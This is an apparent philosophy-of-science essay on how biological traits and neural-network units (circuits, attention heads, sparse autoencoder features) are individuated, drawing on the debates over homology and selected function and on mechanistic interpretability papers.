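1. A trait has a selected function only if it belongs to a lineage of traits with a history of selection for that function.
2. Organisms give birth to organisms, but hearts do not give birth to little hearts. Traits form lineages only as corresponding parts of ancestors and descendants, which is to say as homologues.
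3. So anyone who attributes a selected function to a trait has already assigned it to a type defined by homology.

Homology does not in turn depend on selected function, because traits can be homologous without having any selected function. For instance, a harmful mutation in one species could be homologous to the same mutation in another.

Neander's most influential argument concerned malformed parts. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and she thought this was possible only if biologists define hearts by what selection favoured them for. Griffiths replied that common descent explains it just as well, since malformed and healthy hearts descend from the same ancestral hearts. Development also explains it, without reference to evolutionary history. Griffiths's third lumbar vertebra was damaged, but it was still one of the repeated units that make up a backbone, because a disturbed version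 of the same developmental pattern had produced it.

Biologists also have categories based on selected function. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately, so a category that includes both kinds of wing groups them by the function selection favoured. Biologists call such similarities analogies.

### Whether homology already depends on function

Rosenberg and Neander (2009), in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, accept that selected functions depend on homology but think that homology often depends on selected functions too. They point out that common descent alone cannot make two parts the same, because all living things share ancestors and every organ would then be the same as every other. Biologists therefore also have to specify the respect in which two parts are the same. Bird and bat wings, for example,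 are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. They argue that biologists often specify the trait by its selected function, as when they divide forelimbs into wings, legs and flippers.

Both sides used the example of the malleus and the incus, two tiny bones in the mammalian middle ear. They are homologous to two bones in the jaw hinge of reptiles, which are homologous to gill arches in jawless fish. The three pairs look different, occupy different positions and are not all made of bone. Biologists connect them through intermediate forms, such as *Morganucodon*, a small early mammal in which the same bones served both the jaw and hearing. Rosenberg and Neander point out that biologists accept this chain partly because selection could have favoured each step, so judging the bones to be homologous takes some reasoning about selection.

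This shows that selected functions can be evidence for homology, but it takes a further argument to show that function is part of what makes an ear bone an ear bone. A birth certificate, similarly, is evidence of parentage but isn't what makes someone a parent. In 2002 Neander had suggested that biologists draw lines in a series like this one where what selection favoured changed significantly. That would give three stages, for breathing, jaw support and hearing.

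Griffiths replied that the usual division has at least four stages, two of which support the jaw. The functions also do not change at the same points as the names. In lizards, the quadrate, the jaw bone that corresponds to the incus, already carries vibrations from the ground for hearing, and the first jaws may have evolved to move water through the gills. He thought the break between quadrate and incus was obvious because the two bones look nothing alike. Rosenberg and Neander answered that being able to tell a cup from a saucer by shape does not show that function has nothing to do with being a cup.

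They are right about cups, but that does not show that jaw bones are like cups. Their better argument concerns abnormal parts. A sparrow's broken wing is homologous to a robin's *as a wing*, even though it may not have the usual shape or help the bird fly. They think its selection history makes it a wing. Griffiths could reply that its ancestry makes it a bird's wing, and that "bird's wing" already names a homologous group. That reply seems adequate for this case, but it does not address their more basic point that ancestry cannot be used to classify parts until someone has specified a trait.

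Rosenberg and Neander do not claim that function always specifies the trait. Sometimes structure does, and chemistry may be enough for short stretches of DNA. This dispute is not about whether traits are objective, because what selection favoured in the past is as independent of present interests as ancestry is. They write that classification should carve nature "at its most theoretically important joints" because there are far too many joints to use them all. Each joint may be objective, but its importance depends on what biologists want their theories to explain, which is an interest or something close to one.

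### The circularity argument

If biologists identify traits by selected function, and selected function depends on what traits there are, the whole approach may be circular. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argued that it is. For hearts, the argument goes as follows:

1. A particular heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood.
2. This explanation works only if the organ in question is a heart, that is, if it belongs to the same type as the organs that selection favoured.
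3. What makes it a heart is that it has the function of pumping blood.
4. So its having that function is part of the explanation of why it has that function.

One could avoid the circle by finding another basis for step 3, and Nanay considered two. The first, shape and structure, fails because hearts differ greatly between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. The second, homology, looks more promising but groups too many traits together. An eagle's wings are homologous to the forelegs of an ancient amphibian. If that makes them one type, and selection favoured the forelegs for crawling, then crawling is a function of the eagle's wings.

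A defender might count only *recent* homologues as members of a type. Nanay replied that "recent" would then have to mean different things for different organs. We count an eagle's eyes and an ancient amphibian's eyes as one type, but not the eagle's wings and the amphibian's forelegs, even though the ancestor is equally distant in both cases. He thought this was because selection kept favouring eyes for the same function but began to favour forelimbs for a different one. The defender therefore has to appeal to function again to decide which homologues are recent enough.

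The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. Griffiths's nested groups cause no problem for comparing animals, because a biologist can say that the eagle's wing belongs to both the bird wings and the forelimbs without choosing one as its type. But they leave a gap in the explanation of functions, because a theory of function must specify which group's history counts. Otherwise it will assign the eagle's wings the function of crawling.

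Nanay proposed a definition of a particular trait's function that doesn't mention any other trait. Roughly, doing F is a function of a trait if doing F helps the organism's fitness in the possible situations most like the real one in which the trait does F. A heart that has stopped can still have the function of pumping, because pumping would help if the heart did it. Paddling is not a function of Nanay's left foot, because paddling fast would make no difference to his fitness in the situations most like the real one. He accepted that it might be a function of the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps's feet.

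His theory avoids the circle but makes traits' functions depend on interests again. He said that the situations near enough to consider depend on what someone is trying to explain. Someone studying a person's eyes in a dark bedroom should consider what the eyes would do with the light on. But if all the light in the universe had vanished, that possibility would probably be too remote to consider. The theory also starts with a particular trait, so someone must already have decided, for example, where the foot ends and the leg begins.

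### Replies by way of lineages

Neander and Rosenberg (2012), in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*, tried to keep the historical account by starting with lineages instead of types. A person's heart belongs to a lineage that includes a parent's heart, a grandparent's heart and so on. Selection may favour different effects in different stretches of a lineage. If it favours pumping in one stretch, the organs in that stretch have the function of pumping, and for the same reason they belong to one type. Function and type both depend on selection in the lineage, so each can be explained without the other.

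Nanay (2012), in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, replied that appealing to lineage does not solve the problem. To say that his heart is on the same lineage as his mother's, one has to identify an organ in her body *as a heart*. That already uses the type "heart", so if hearts are defined by their function, the account is still circular.

Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, showed how to build the lineage without using the type. Being on the same lineage is transitive. If one kidney is on the same lineage as a second, and the second is on the same lineage as a third, then the first is on the same lineage as the third. So we can connect a person's kidney to a parent's, the parent's to a grandparent's, and so on back to that of a primate ten million years ago, without comparing the first and last directly.

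Each step compares consecutive generations, between which development changes very little. One can therefore describe what a child inherits in terms of genes, other contents of the egg and sperm, and chemical signals between cells, without saying what any of it is for. Over millions of years, different genes may come to build the same organ. Rosenberg and Neander had argued that only the genes' functions could then make the developmental pathway the same one, and they compared the puzzle to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. Capraru replied that no pathway switches to entirely new genes in a single generation, so the comparison holds at each step.

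This seems to remove the circularity. Capraru left open whether categories that span long periods, such as "mammalian ear bone", depend on function, because explaining a function does not require such categories. But the chain of descent does not determine where a trait begins and ends within a body. One could also trace the left half of a kidney back through the generations, just as Bock and von Wahlert could treat half a hand as a feature. Capraru's argument makes it objective that two organs belong to one line of descent, once someone has picked out an organ to trace.

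### Development as a source of boundaries

Development might provide the boundaries between parts that ancestry does not. Günter Wagner, an evolutionary biologist, objected that defining homology by common descent assumes that a parent and its offspring have the same parts. According to Griffiths, Wagner wanted to explain why some parts persist for millions of years as "coherent units of evolutionary change". A developmental definition counts two parts as the same if a theory of how organisms develop treats them as instances of one phenomenon. This definition can also apply to repeated parts of a single animal, such as vertebrae, which did not descend from one another.

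A claim of homology has to specify whether two things are homologous as genes, as developmental processes or as structures, because shared genes and homologous structures do not always occur together. Griffiths gives an example of each without the other. Insects and vertebrates use some of the same genetic mechanisms to make eyes, but the insect's compound eye and the vertebrate's eye evolved separately as structures. Some mole voles of the genus *Ellobius* have lost the Y chromosome and the gene that starts male development in other mammals, yet their male characteristics are homologous to those of other mammals.

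Wagner, James DiFrisco and Alan Love have developed a model that tries to do this. In their model, a "character identity mechanism" makes a body part the part it is, and is distinct from whatever gives the part a particular size or shape. According to DiFrisco and Ramsey, this mechanism is a group of proteins that jointly control which genes are active in a type of cell, a network of signals between types of cell and the material around them in a tissue, and a network of signalling pathways between cells in an organ. If every organ had one such mechanism, biologists could in principle count organs by counting mechanisms.

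That would base the division on the organism's own workings and presuppose nothing about selection. But biologists have not worked out the detailed mechanisms for most parts. The model also covers only cell types, tissues and organs, so biologists could not use it to decide whether running speed or a courtship display is one trait or several.

Quasi-independence, the ability of a trait to vary without much change in the rest of the organism, is more general. DiFrisco and Ramsey distinguish two claims that people might take from Lewontin's article on it. The weaker is that complex adaptations can evolve only if organisms have some parts that vary separately. If every change to a leg also changed the heart and the eyes, selection could hardly improve one without spoiling another. Biologists widely accept this claim, but it does not determine which parts are traits. The stronger claim is that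 something is a trait only if it is quasi-independent, and that a biologist who has described something that isn't should redescribe it at a higher or lower level.

Only the stronger claim gives a criterion, and it faces the problem of degrees that Weber's flies illustrated. How strongly regions of a body vary together is a fact about the animal, but the number of traits can depend on the cut-off a biologist uses to group them. Suppose the strength of this tendency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for regions A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. If the biologist treats linked regions as one trait when the link is stronger than the cut-off, a cut-off of 0.9 gives three traits, 0.6 gives two (A with B, and C), and 0.4 gives only one, because B connects A to C.

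Now suppose the link between A and B has a strength of 0.9, and the links between the other two pairs have a strength of only 0.1. Any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 gives two traits. So even though independence comes in degrees, a boundary is not arbitrary when there is a wide gap between strong and weak links. There may be such a gap between a fly's wing and its leg even if there is none between neighbouring patches of the wing.

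Overlap is harder to deal with. Some biologists identify parts by how strongly their components interact rather than by how they vary. They count a set of components as a part if the components interact more with each other than with anything outside the set. But as DiFrisco and Ramsey note, a hormone can interact strongly with components of several parts. Even if biologists agree on how strong the interactions must be, the same piece of tissue may then belong to many parts, and the parts change as the organism develops.

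### Why the number of traits matters

Testing adaptationism, the claim that most traits are adaptations, requires counting traits, though studying how the heart pumps does not. DiFrisco and Ramsey think that some defenders of adaptationism count in a way that assumes the answer. In 1993, Hudson Kern Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed judging a trait against alternatives, including those that harmful mutations keep producing. In an organism that is already well adapted, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so nearly every feature that can be compared with a mutant version will be better than that version and count as an adaptation. Adaptationism then comes out true largely because of how Reeve and Sherman picked out the traits.

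A biologist who groups features by the developmental network that produces them would count traits differently. Suppose that separate mutations can alter each of twelve features of an animal, and that selection maintains nine of them. A biologist who counts each feature as a trait finds that 9 of 12 traits, or 75%, are adaptations. But if one network produces those nine features and the other three develop separately, a biologist who groups features by network counts four traits, of which only one, or 25%, is an adaptation. The two biologists agree about every mutation and every effect of selection but disagree about whether most traits are adaptations.

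Dropping the word "most" and saying that any given trait is probably an adaptation doesn't help either. If an organism has indefinitely many traits, selection has not had time to shape more than a small fraction of them, so the claim is false, but we learn nothing about evolution from that. DiFrisco and Ramsey suggest instead asking about particular traits biologists have defined in advance, or treating adaptationism as advice to look for adaptive explanations. They would prefer a better way of individuating traits, partly because biologists also need one for other work. Biologists sometimes measure an organism's complexity by its number of parts, for instance, and a gene's influence by the number of traits it affects.

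### Different divisions for different aims

The philosophers of biology Ingo Brigandt and Alan Love are pluralists who think biologists with different aims may need to divide organisms in different ways, though each division must still fit the facts. Griffiths draws on Brigandt's work to explain why biologists still use two concepts of homology. Researchers who reconstruct family trees need to match parts between species, so a concept based on common descent suits them. Researchers who study development also want to know why an animal has many similar vertebrae, so they need a concept that applies within one body.

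The second group treats a person's neck and lumbar vertebrae as instances of one repeated part, while the first group would look for the counterpart of each in another species. Neither group is mistaken, but anyone who said that squid and humans inherited their similar eyes from an ancestor with such eyes would be wrong, whatever their aims, because that kind of eye evolved separately in the two lineages.

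Love has written about a similar choice over what makes a trait new. Biologists used to stress new functions, as when jaws allowed fish to do something their ancestors could not. More recently, as Griffiths describes it, they have looked for structures with no counterpart in earlier animals, such as the turtle's shell. The two standards pick out different events in evolution, and whether a given event meets either standard is a matter of fact.

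Pluralism works well when biologists divide organisms differently because they have different aims. It helps less with adaptationism, because the two biologists who counted 75% and 25% were trying to answer the same question.

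## Philosophical arguments about the units of neural networks

Researchers often compare neural networks to biological systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, for example, compares the levels of explanation for a network to the levels of cells, organs and ecosystems. It does not address whether causal roles, selection or common descent could determine what counts as one feature or one circuit. Applying those criteria to networks therefore means extrapolating from biology, and networks are quite different from biological systems in some respects.

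### Circuits as causal roles

Cummins's account of function applies to circuits almost unchanged. For example, the induction head in a small transformer could have the function of copying the token that followed an earlier match, relative to the model's capacity to continue a repeated sequence. Relative to another capacity, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, the same head might have no function. As with glial cells and the nervous system, the analyst chooses the capacity, and what the head does then determines whether it belongs to the circuit.

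*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* follows a standard definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain some phenomenon. Any mechanism, including a circuit, is therefore defined relative to a phenomenon. Researchers have to describe the phenomenon before they can look for the parts responsible for it, and a closer study of the model's behaviour, including where it breaks down, may change which parts they look for.

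Cummins also gave criteria for when an analysis is worth having. Suppose someone explains how a language model recognises Arabic by pointing to a latent that is active on Arabic text. The latent has much the same capacity as the model, so this explains little. It shows where the model keeps the information, but not whether the latent responds only to the letters of the alphabet or also to grammar, which is most of what we wanted to know. The induction circuit is a better explanation because neither of its heads can continue a sequence alone.

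Ablating, or removing, part of a network does not by itself establish the part's causal role. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does, using songbirds as an example. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head. If removing a head lowers the model's margin for the right answer by 0.2, the head may have contributed 0.2, or it may have contributed 2 while other heads made up 1.8 after its removal.

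### Training history as selection history

Most networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly (the weight's gradient) and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that should lower the loss. One could adapt the selected-effect account by saying that a component has the function of producing an effect if training made the component the way it is because that effect lowered the loss.

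This would separate a component's function from its by-products, as the historical account separates the heart's pumping from the sound it makes. It would also allow for malfunction. An attention head that copies the wrong name on a strange prompt could still have the function of copying the right one.

Interpretability researchers say that networks represent things, and whatever can represent something can also misrepresent it, so they need a notion of representation that allows for error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and researchers can patch the pattern in to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it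 had it. But a direction that is active on both dogs and wolves could represent dogs, in which case the model is mistaken about wolves, or it could represent dogs-or-wolves, in which case there is no mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists the training examples, the model's inputs and outputs, and its other representations as things that might determine what a direction represents.

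Training history is less helpful with boundaries. Natural selection works on a population of organisms that reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network. If the weights have gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, and the step size η is small, one step changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Each weight therefore contributes its own share of the reduction in loss. If three weights have gradients of 3, 1 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, their shares are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04. The first and third together lowered the loss by 0.13, whether they sit in the same attention head or at opposite ends of the network. So every group of weights has a history of lowering the loss, even one as gerrymandered as Allen's toes plus nose. With larger steps the weights also interact, but interaction comes in degrees, so someone would need to choose a threshold to group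 the weights that interact strongly.

A training history might therefore show what a component is for once someone has picked the component out. Even that would take evidence that researchers mostly don't have yet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and done much less to explain how and why those mechanisms form.

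### Inspection, retraining and common descent

Interpretability researchers can observe everything in a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that they know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can intervene anywhere with complete precision. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell. Researchers can also save copies of a network during training, or change something and train it again, whereas biologists cannot observe the ancestors of living birds. Because they can obtain all the evidence, researchers who disagree about a network's units either have not yet done the right calculation or have no agreed criterion for what counts as a unit.

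Only some neural networks share a common ancestor. Two networks trained from different random starting weights do not, so if both develop an induction head, the resemblance is like that between the eyes of squid and humans, which evolved separately. But developers often fine-tune copies of a trained network by training them further on new data, and those copies do share an ancestor. The fifth head in the third layer of one copy corresponds to the fifth head in the third layer of another, even if fine-tuning has changed what either head does, much as mammals' ear bones correspond to the jaw bones they evolved from.

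Capraru's way of tracing a kidney from parent to child works even better for attention heads, because a researcher can follow a head through every step of training. It also has the same limitation, since a researcher could trace half a head equally well. Directions are harder to trace than heads because they have no fixed location in the network. A researcher needs a rule to match a latent in one copy with a counterpart in the other, and knowing that the copies share an origin is not enough to establish that rule.

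### When several divisions work equally well

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* criticises the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a network into units, which it calls the "One True Decomposition". Researchers who train SAEs with different settings get coarser or finer sets of latents and have no principled way to choose between them. They tend to treat this as a problem because they make this assumption. Without it, they could choose one division for controlling a model's outputs and another for detecting deception, as biologists choose between studying organs and studying cells.

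The first version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, from June 2025, advised researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror the "real" structure of a network. The later version refers to the *unique* "real" structure. This claim is easier to defend, because someone can deny that there is only one correct decomposition and still think that some decompositions are incorrect.

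Nor do nested levels count against objectivity. An account of how ion channels make a neuron fire does not compete with an account of what the neuron does in the brain, and both may be right about where their parts begin and end. A stronger argument from plurality concerns rival divisions at one level:

1. Several divisions of a network meet every criterion that researchers have stated.
2. If one of them were objectively correct, something would make it better than the others.
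3. So none of them is objectively correct.

One reply is that researchers may not have stated enough criteria. Another accepts the conclusion but looks for something objective in what the rival divisions share. For example, two people could describe the same plane in three-dimensional space using different axes, one using (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the other using (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The first would give the point (3, 1, 0) the coordinates 3 and 1, and the second would give it 2 and 1, but they would agree that the plane has two dimensions, contains this point, and doesn't contain (0, 0, 1). The plane is objective even though either person could have chosen other axes.

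Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes show how this might work in a network. Suppose the directions for the colours and shapes are all at right angles. The dictionary of six separate properties and the dictionary of nine combinations can both express the direction that turns a red object blue, because subtracting "red square" from "blue square" leaves blue minus red. But no weighted sum of the nine combinations gives blue by itself. The six properties span six dimensions, while the nine combinations span only the five that the inputs use. The two dictionaries therefore share structure that is real enough to support an intervention, but that structure is not a list of features.

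Hu and colleagues cite a case of this kind, in which individual features varied across separately trained SAEs but subspaces were reproducible. The reply would be weaker if rival divisions shared very little. For instance, two sets of axes for all of activation space share only the space itself, which can be identified without an SAE.

Researchers also need a criterion for when two descriptions give the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal one. It treats a network's interpretation as more abstract than its circuits and representations, and proves that similarity between representations can be used to describe when interpretations are equivalent. A stricter criterion would count fewer explanations as equivalent, so whether two explanations are the same depends partly on the criterion.

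Structural realism is a related position in the philosophy of science. When scientists replace a theory, they often abandon the objects it described but keep much of its mathematics, so structural realists believe in the mathematical structure more than in the objects. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, looked for this position in five papers on neural networks and found it in none. This is weak evidence about the field, because the sample was small, one person classified the papers, and they were mostly general works on explanation and interpretability rather than studies of SAEs or circuits.

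### Whether shorter descriptions pick out real patterns

Perhaps some divisions are better because they give shorter descriptions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every bit. Listing a string of 1,000 zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits. If the digits alternate except in ten places, stating the rule and the positions of the ten exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes a little over 100. Someone who never noticed the alternation would miss something about the string and be worse at predicting how it continues.

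Whether such a description exists does not depend on anyone's interests, but there may be more than one. Dennett thought that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each treating different parts of it as noise, and that both patterns could be real. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits to state and leaves ten exceptions, while another takes 60 bits and leaves six. If each exception takes 10 bits to record, both descriptions total 120 bits, so both observers have found a real pattern.

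An analyst could choose the units that give the shortest description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that researchers aim to reduce the description length of their explanations, and uses measures of faithfulness and complexity as more manageable substitutes for it. Such a rule can change which division of the coloured shapes is best. If all nine combinations are equally common, specifying an input takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, whether one names a colour and a shape or picks one of the nine combinations. But the dictionary of separate properties has only six directions to describe, while the dictionary of combinations has nine. The separate properties therefore give the shorter description overall, although the combinations incur a smaller sparsity penalty. If only blue squares, red circles and green triangles occurred, a dictionary of just those three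 combinations would be shorter still.

If the best division of a network is the one with the shortest description, it depends on the text that analysts choose as data and on the language of the description, because a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* allows for subjective priors, and concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, holds that good explanations compress observations by using regularities in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand.

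A pattern in what a model does may also be real without corresponding to a separate part inside it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that linguists have identified many of the real patterns of language, and that anyone explaining how a language model handles language must use their concepts or reinvent them. They add that models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe, but in a continuous geometry that need not match any particular theory of grammar. If they are right, the concept "subject of the sentence" could be necessary for describing a model even if no direction in its activations matched that concept exactly.

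### Whether networks consist entirely of features

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that every variable in a network's computation is a direction in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If that were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely, and a safety researcher could in principle search it for dangerous entries.

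It is hard to say what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" may be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Making an SAE's dictionary larger does not settle this, since an SAE with one latent for every training example could reconstruct all the examples without explaining anything. Some variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter. The counter is a legitimate part of the program, but someone who studied only which inputs made it high would struggle to work out what it was for.

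A system may also act on knowledge that it does not store in any variable. In another essay, *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett argued against the assumption that all computation uses explicit representations. A chess program might choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead and found better positions on average. An engineer could find where the program stores its choice, but there may be no place where it stores the reason. A program also cannot follow every rule by looking up a representation of it, because it would then need a further rule for using that representation, and so on without end.

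There are good reasons to expect many concepts to have directions in a network's activation space, though they support only that weak claim. If a network makes a decision by comparing a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, the weights define a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two outcomes. If it combines concepts freely, it can keep them apart more easily by giving each its own part of the space.

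The strong claim is hard to refute because, when an analysis leaves part of a network unexplained, current methods cannot easily show whether that part consists of something other than directions or of directions that people find unintelligible. A structure that clearly contributes to the computation but needs several dimensions at once would be better evidence against the claim, and Barez and colleagues list some candidates. A defender could call those structures features too, but then "feature" would mean little more than "part".

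Particular features may be objective even if the strong feature hypothesis is false. For example, a network could have a sharply bounded direction for refusing requests even though no complete list of its features exists.

### Whether networks contain an explanation to discover

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that handles new data well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers discover rather than invent. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account that uses the structures the network has learned to explain its behaviour on some range of inputs. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones. This is stricter than the usual standard, which two quite different algorithms could both meet by producing the same outputs.

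They support this view with an argument that philosophers have long used to defend belief in electrons. Scientific theories make very accurate new predictions, and that would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

1. Networks predict new data very well. That would be a miracle if their representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world.
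2. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and passes causal tests. That would be a miracle if it did not correspond, at least roughly, to the network's own mechanism.

They conclude that we should be realists about features, as variables in the computation, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

The argument gives some support to realism but much less to uniqueness. Two people who use different axes for the same plane will make identical predictions about every point on it. Likewise, both dictionaries of coloured shapes predict the activations perfectly, which is no miracle because each is a correct description. A structural realist could accept both steps and conclude only that researchers have found the structure the two dictionaries share.

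An explanation can also match the activations and still be a poor one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a full record of the network's calculations on an input is always available and amounts to a formal proof of the output. This record matches the activations as well as any explanation could, but it explains little. To rule it out, they ask for explanations that are compact and use the concepts the network learned. However, judging compactness again requires deciding how to measure length, and appealing to the network's concepts assumes that we can already tell one concept from another.

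Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the *best* explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The best explanation also depends on the interpreter's theory, since a researcher who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

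These concessions are compatible with a single underlying mechanism, just as maps at several scales can show one coastline. But they make it less likely that the units in any particular explanation have boundaries independent of the analyst. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that there may be "alien concepts", which would matter to a network's behaviour but which humans could not understand. Human interests could hardly determine the boundaries of such concepts. The two authors conjecture that few or none are important, but they offer no argument for this and leave it to future work.

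### Agreement between independent methods

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1981 that we have good reason to believe in things that several independent methods all detect, which he called robust. In an earlier essay, he compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. People who divide granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity will draw roughly the same boundaries. People who divide a fly into organs, cell types or developmental regions will draw different boundaries, although each division may be a good one.

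Researchers could test a network in the same way. They could divide it by which components vary together, by the features a sparse autoencoder finds, and by the effects of ablation, and then compare the boundaries. If the boundaries coincide, as they do in granite, they are hard to attribute to any one method. They might instead differ from method to method, as they do in a fly.

Agreement between methods is evidence that a unit is real only if the methods can fail independently. Suppose each of two methods has a 20% chance of reporting a unit that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 4%, but if they share the flaw that causes the error, it is still 20%. Wimsatt discussed an example from biology, in which several mathematical models agreed that selection between groups is a weak force. Michael Wade had found that the models shared assumptions unfavourable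 to group selection. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random starts also share assumptions, since both treat features as sparse and linear. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on the random start, but it gives no independent support to those assumptions.

Hu and colleagues recommend something close to Wimsatt's test. They want researchers to treat their choice of unit, whether neurons, features, circuits or something larger, as a hypothesis. They propose that researchers first specify what they want to explain and then look for evidence at neighbouring levels, because researchers too easily assume that a network organises its computation at whatever level their method gave promising results. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists can still read information about a task from the remaining neurons after excluding every neuron that responds selectively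 to it, so an account based only on selective neurons would miss part of the organisation. But other researchers have found single units in artificial networks that are easy to interpret and affect behaviour. The right level can therefore differ from case to case.

Once researchers have an explanation, they should check which parts of it stay the same when they change the method, the task or the random initialization. Hu and colleagues expect this to sometimes lead researchers to replace the original unit with a more abstract one, and sometimes show that several levels of abstraction each capture part of the mechanism.

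Treating a unit as a hypothesis makes sense only if the hypothesis could be wrong, so it matters that researchers specify the question first. The claim that attention heads are the units of a network is too vague to test, but researchers can test whether two particular heads, and no others, are needed to continue a repeated sequence.

Different kinds of stability also support different claims. If several methods find the same boundary in one network, that is evidence that the boundary is not an artefact of a method. Finding a unit in separately trained networks is evidence that the unit is common, but a unit that occurs in only one network could have an equally sharp boundary. A unit that only one method detects may still be real, like the magnetised iron filing in Joshi and colleagues' example.

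## When mathematics picks out a unique decomposition

Whether a network has a unique set of units is partly a mathematical question. Researchers specify what counts as a decomposition and what a good one must achieve, then work out how many candidates qualify. Usually the best answer is one candidate *up to* harmless changes, such as the order of the units. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of candidates that nobody could distinguish on the available evidence. They stress that identifiability concerns what researchers can recover, not what exists. For any uniqueness theorem, we therefore need to know how large the equivalence class is and what assumptions make it that small.

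### Coordinates and the standing of neurons

Suppose one linear layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, and the output stays the same:

W₂A⁻¹(AW₁x) = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are now Ah instead of h. Since A can rotate, stretch or shear the axes, the computation gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. The same is nearly true of a transformer's residual stream. Many transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, by subtracting the average of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. This normalisation rules out shears and uneven stretches, but still allows any rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed.

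A ReLU between the two layers removes most of this freedom. The next layer can undo a change A only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ah) = B·ReLU(h) for every h. If h has no positive coordinates, the right side is zero, so A cannot have negative entries. A row of A also cannot have two positive entries, because a negative coordinate of h could then partly cancel a positive one on the left side, while on the right side ReLU sets the negative coordinate to zero before B is applied. For example, (3, −1) and (3, −2) both become (3, 0) after ReLU, so B gives the same output for both, but a neuron that added the two coordinates would output 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

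The only changes left are reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive number. For instance, we can double everything that feeds into a neuron and halve its outgoing weights. We therefore cannot judge a neuron's importance from its activations without also considering its outgoing weights. Some networks may allow other changes. If a neuron is never active, for example, its outgoing weights can be anything.

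The neurons of a ReLU layer are objective units in one sense, because the network applies a threshold to each of them separately, whatever an analyst wants to explain. A neuron may still lack a single meaning, since the value being thresholded may mix evidence for cats with evidence for cars. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that evidence for networks using neurons to encode information is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with particular neurons.

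The residual stream can have special directions even though it has no special axes. If a later layer reads the stream only along one direction, that direction matters to the computation. Rotating the axes changes the direction's coordinates but not the information the layer reads.

### Unique sparse codes for a fixed dictionary

Apart from a constant term, an SAE's decoder reconstructs an activation vector as a = Df, where the columns of D are the latents' directions and f lists the latents' activations. If D has more columns than a has coordinates, infinitely many choices of f can give the same a. Requiring f to be sparse may still single out one of them.

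The classical result uses the *spark* of D, which is the smallest number of columns of D that are linearly dependent. (Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero.) If f rebuilds a exactly and has fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries, then every other list that rebuilds a exactly has more non-zero entries than f.

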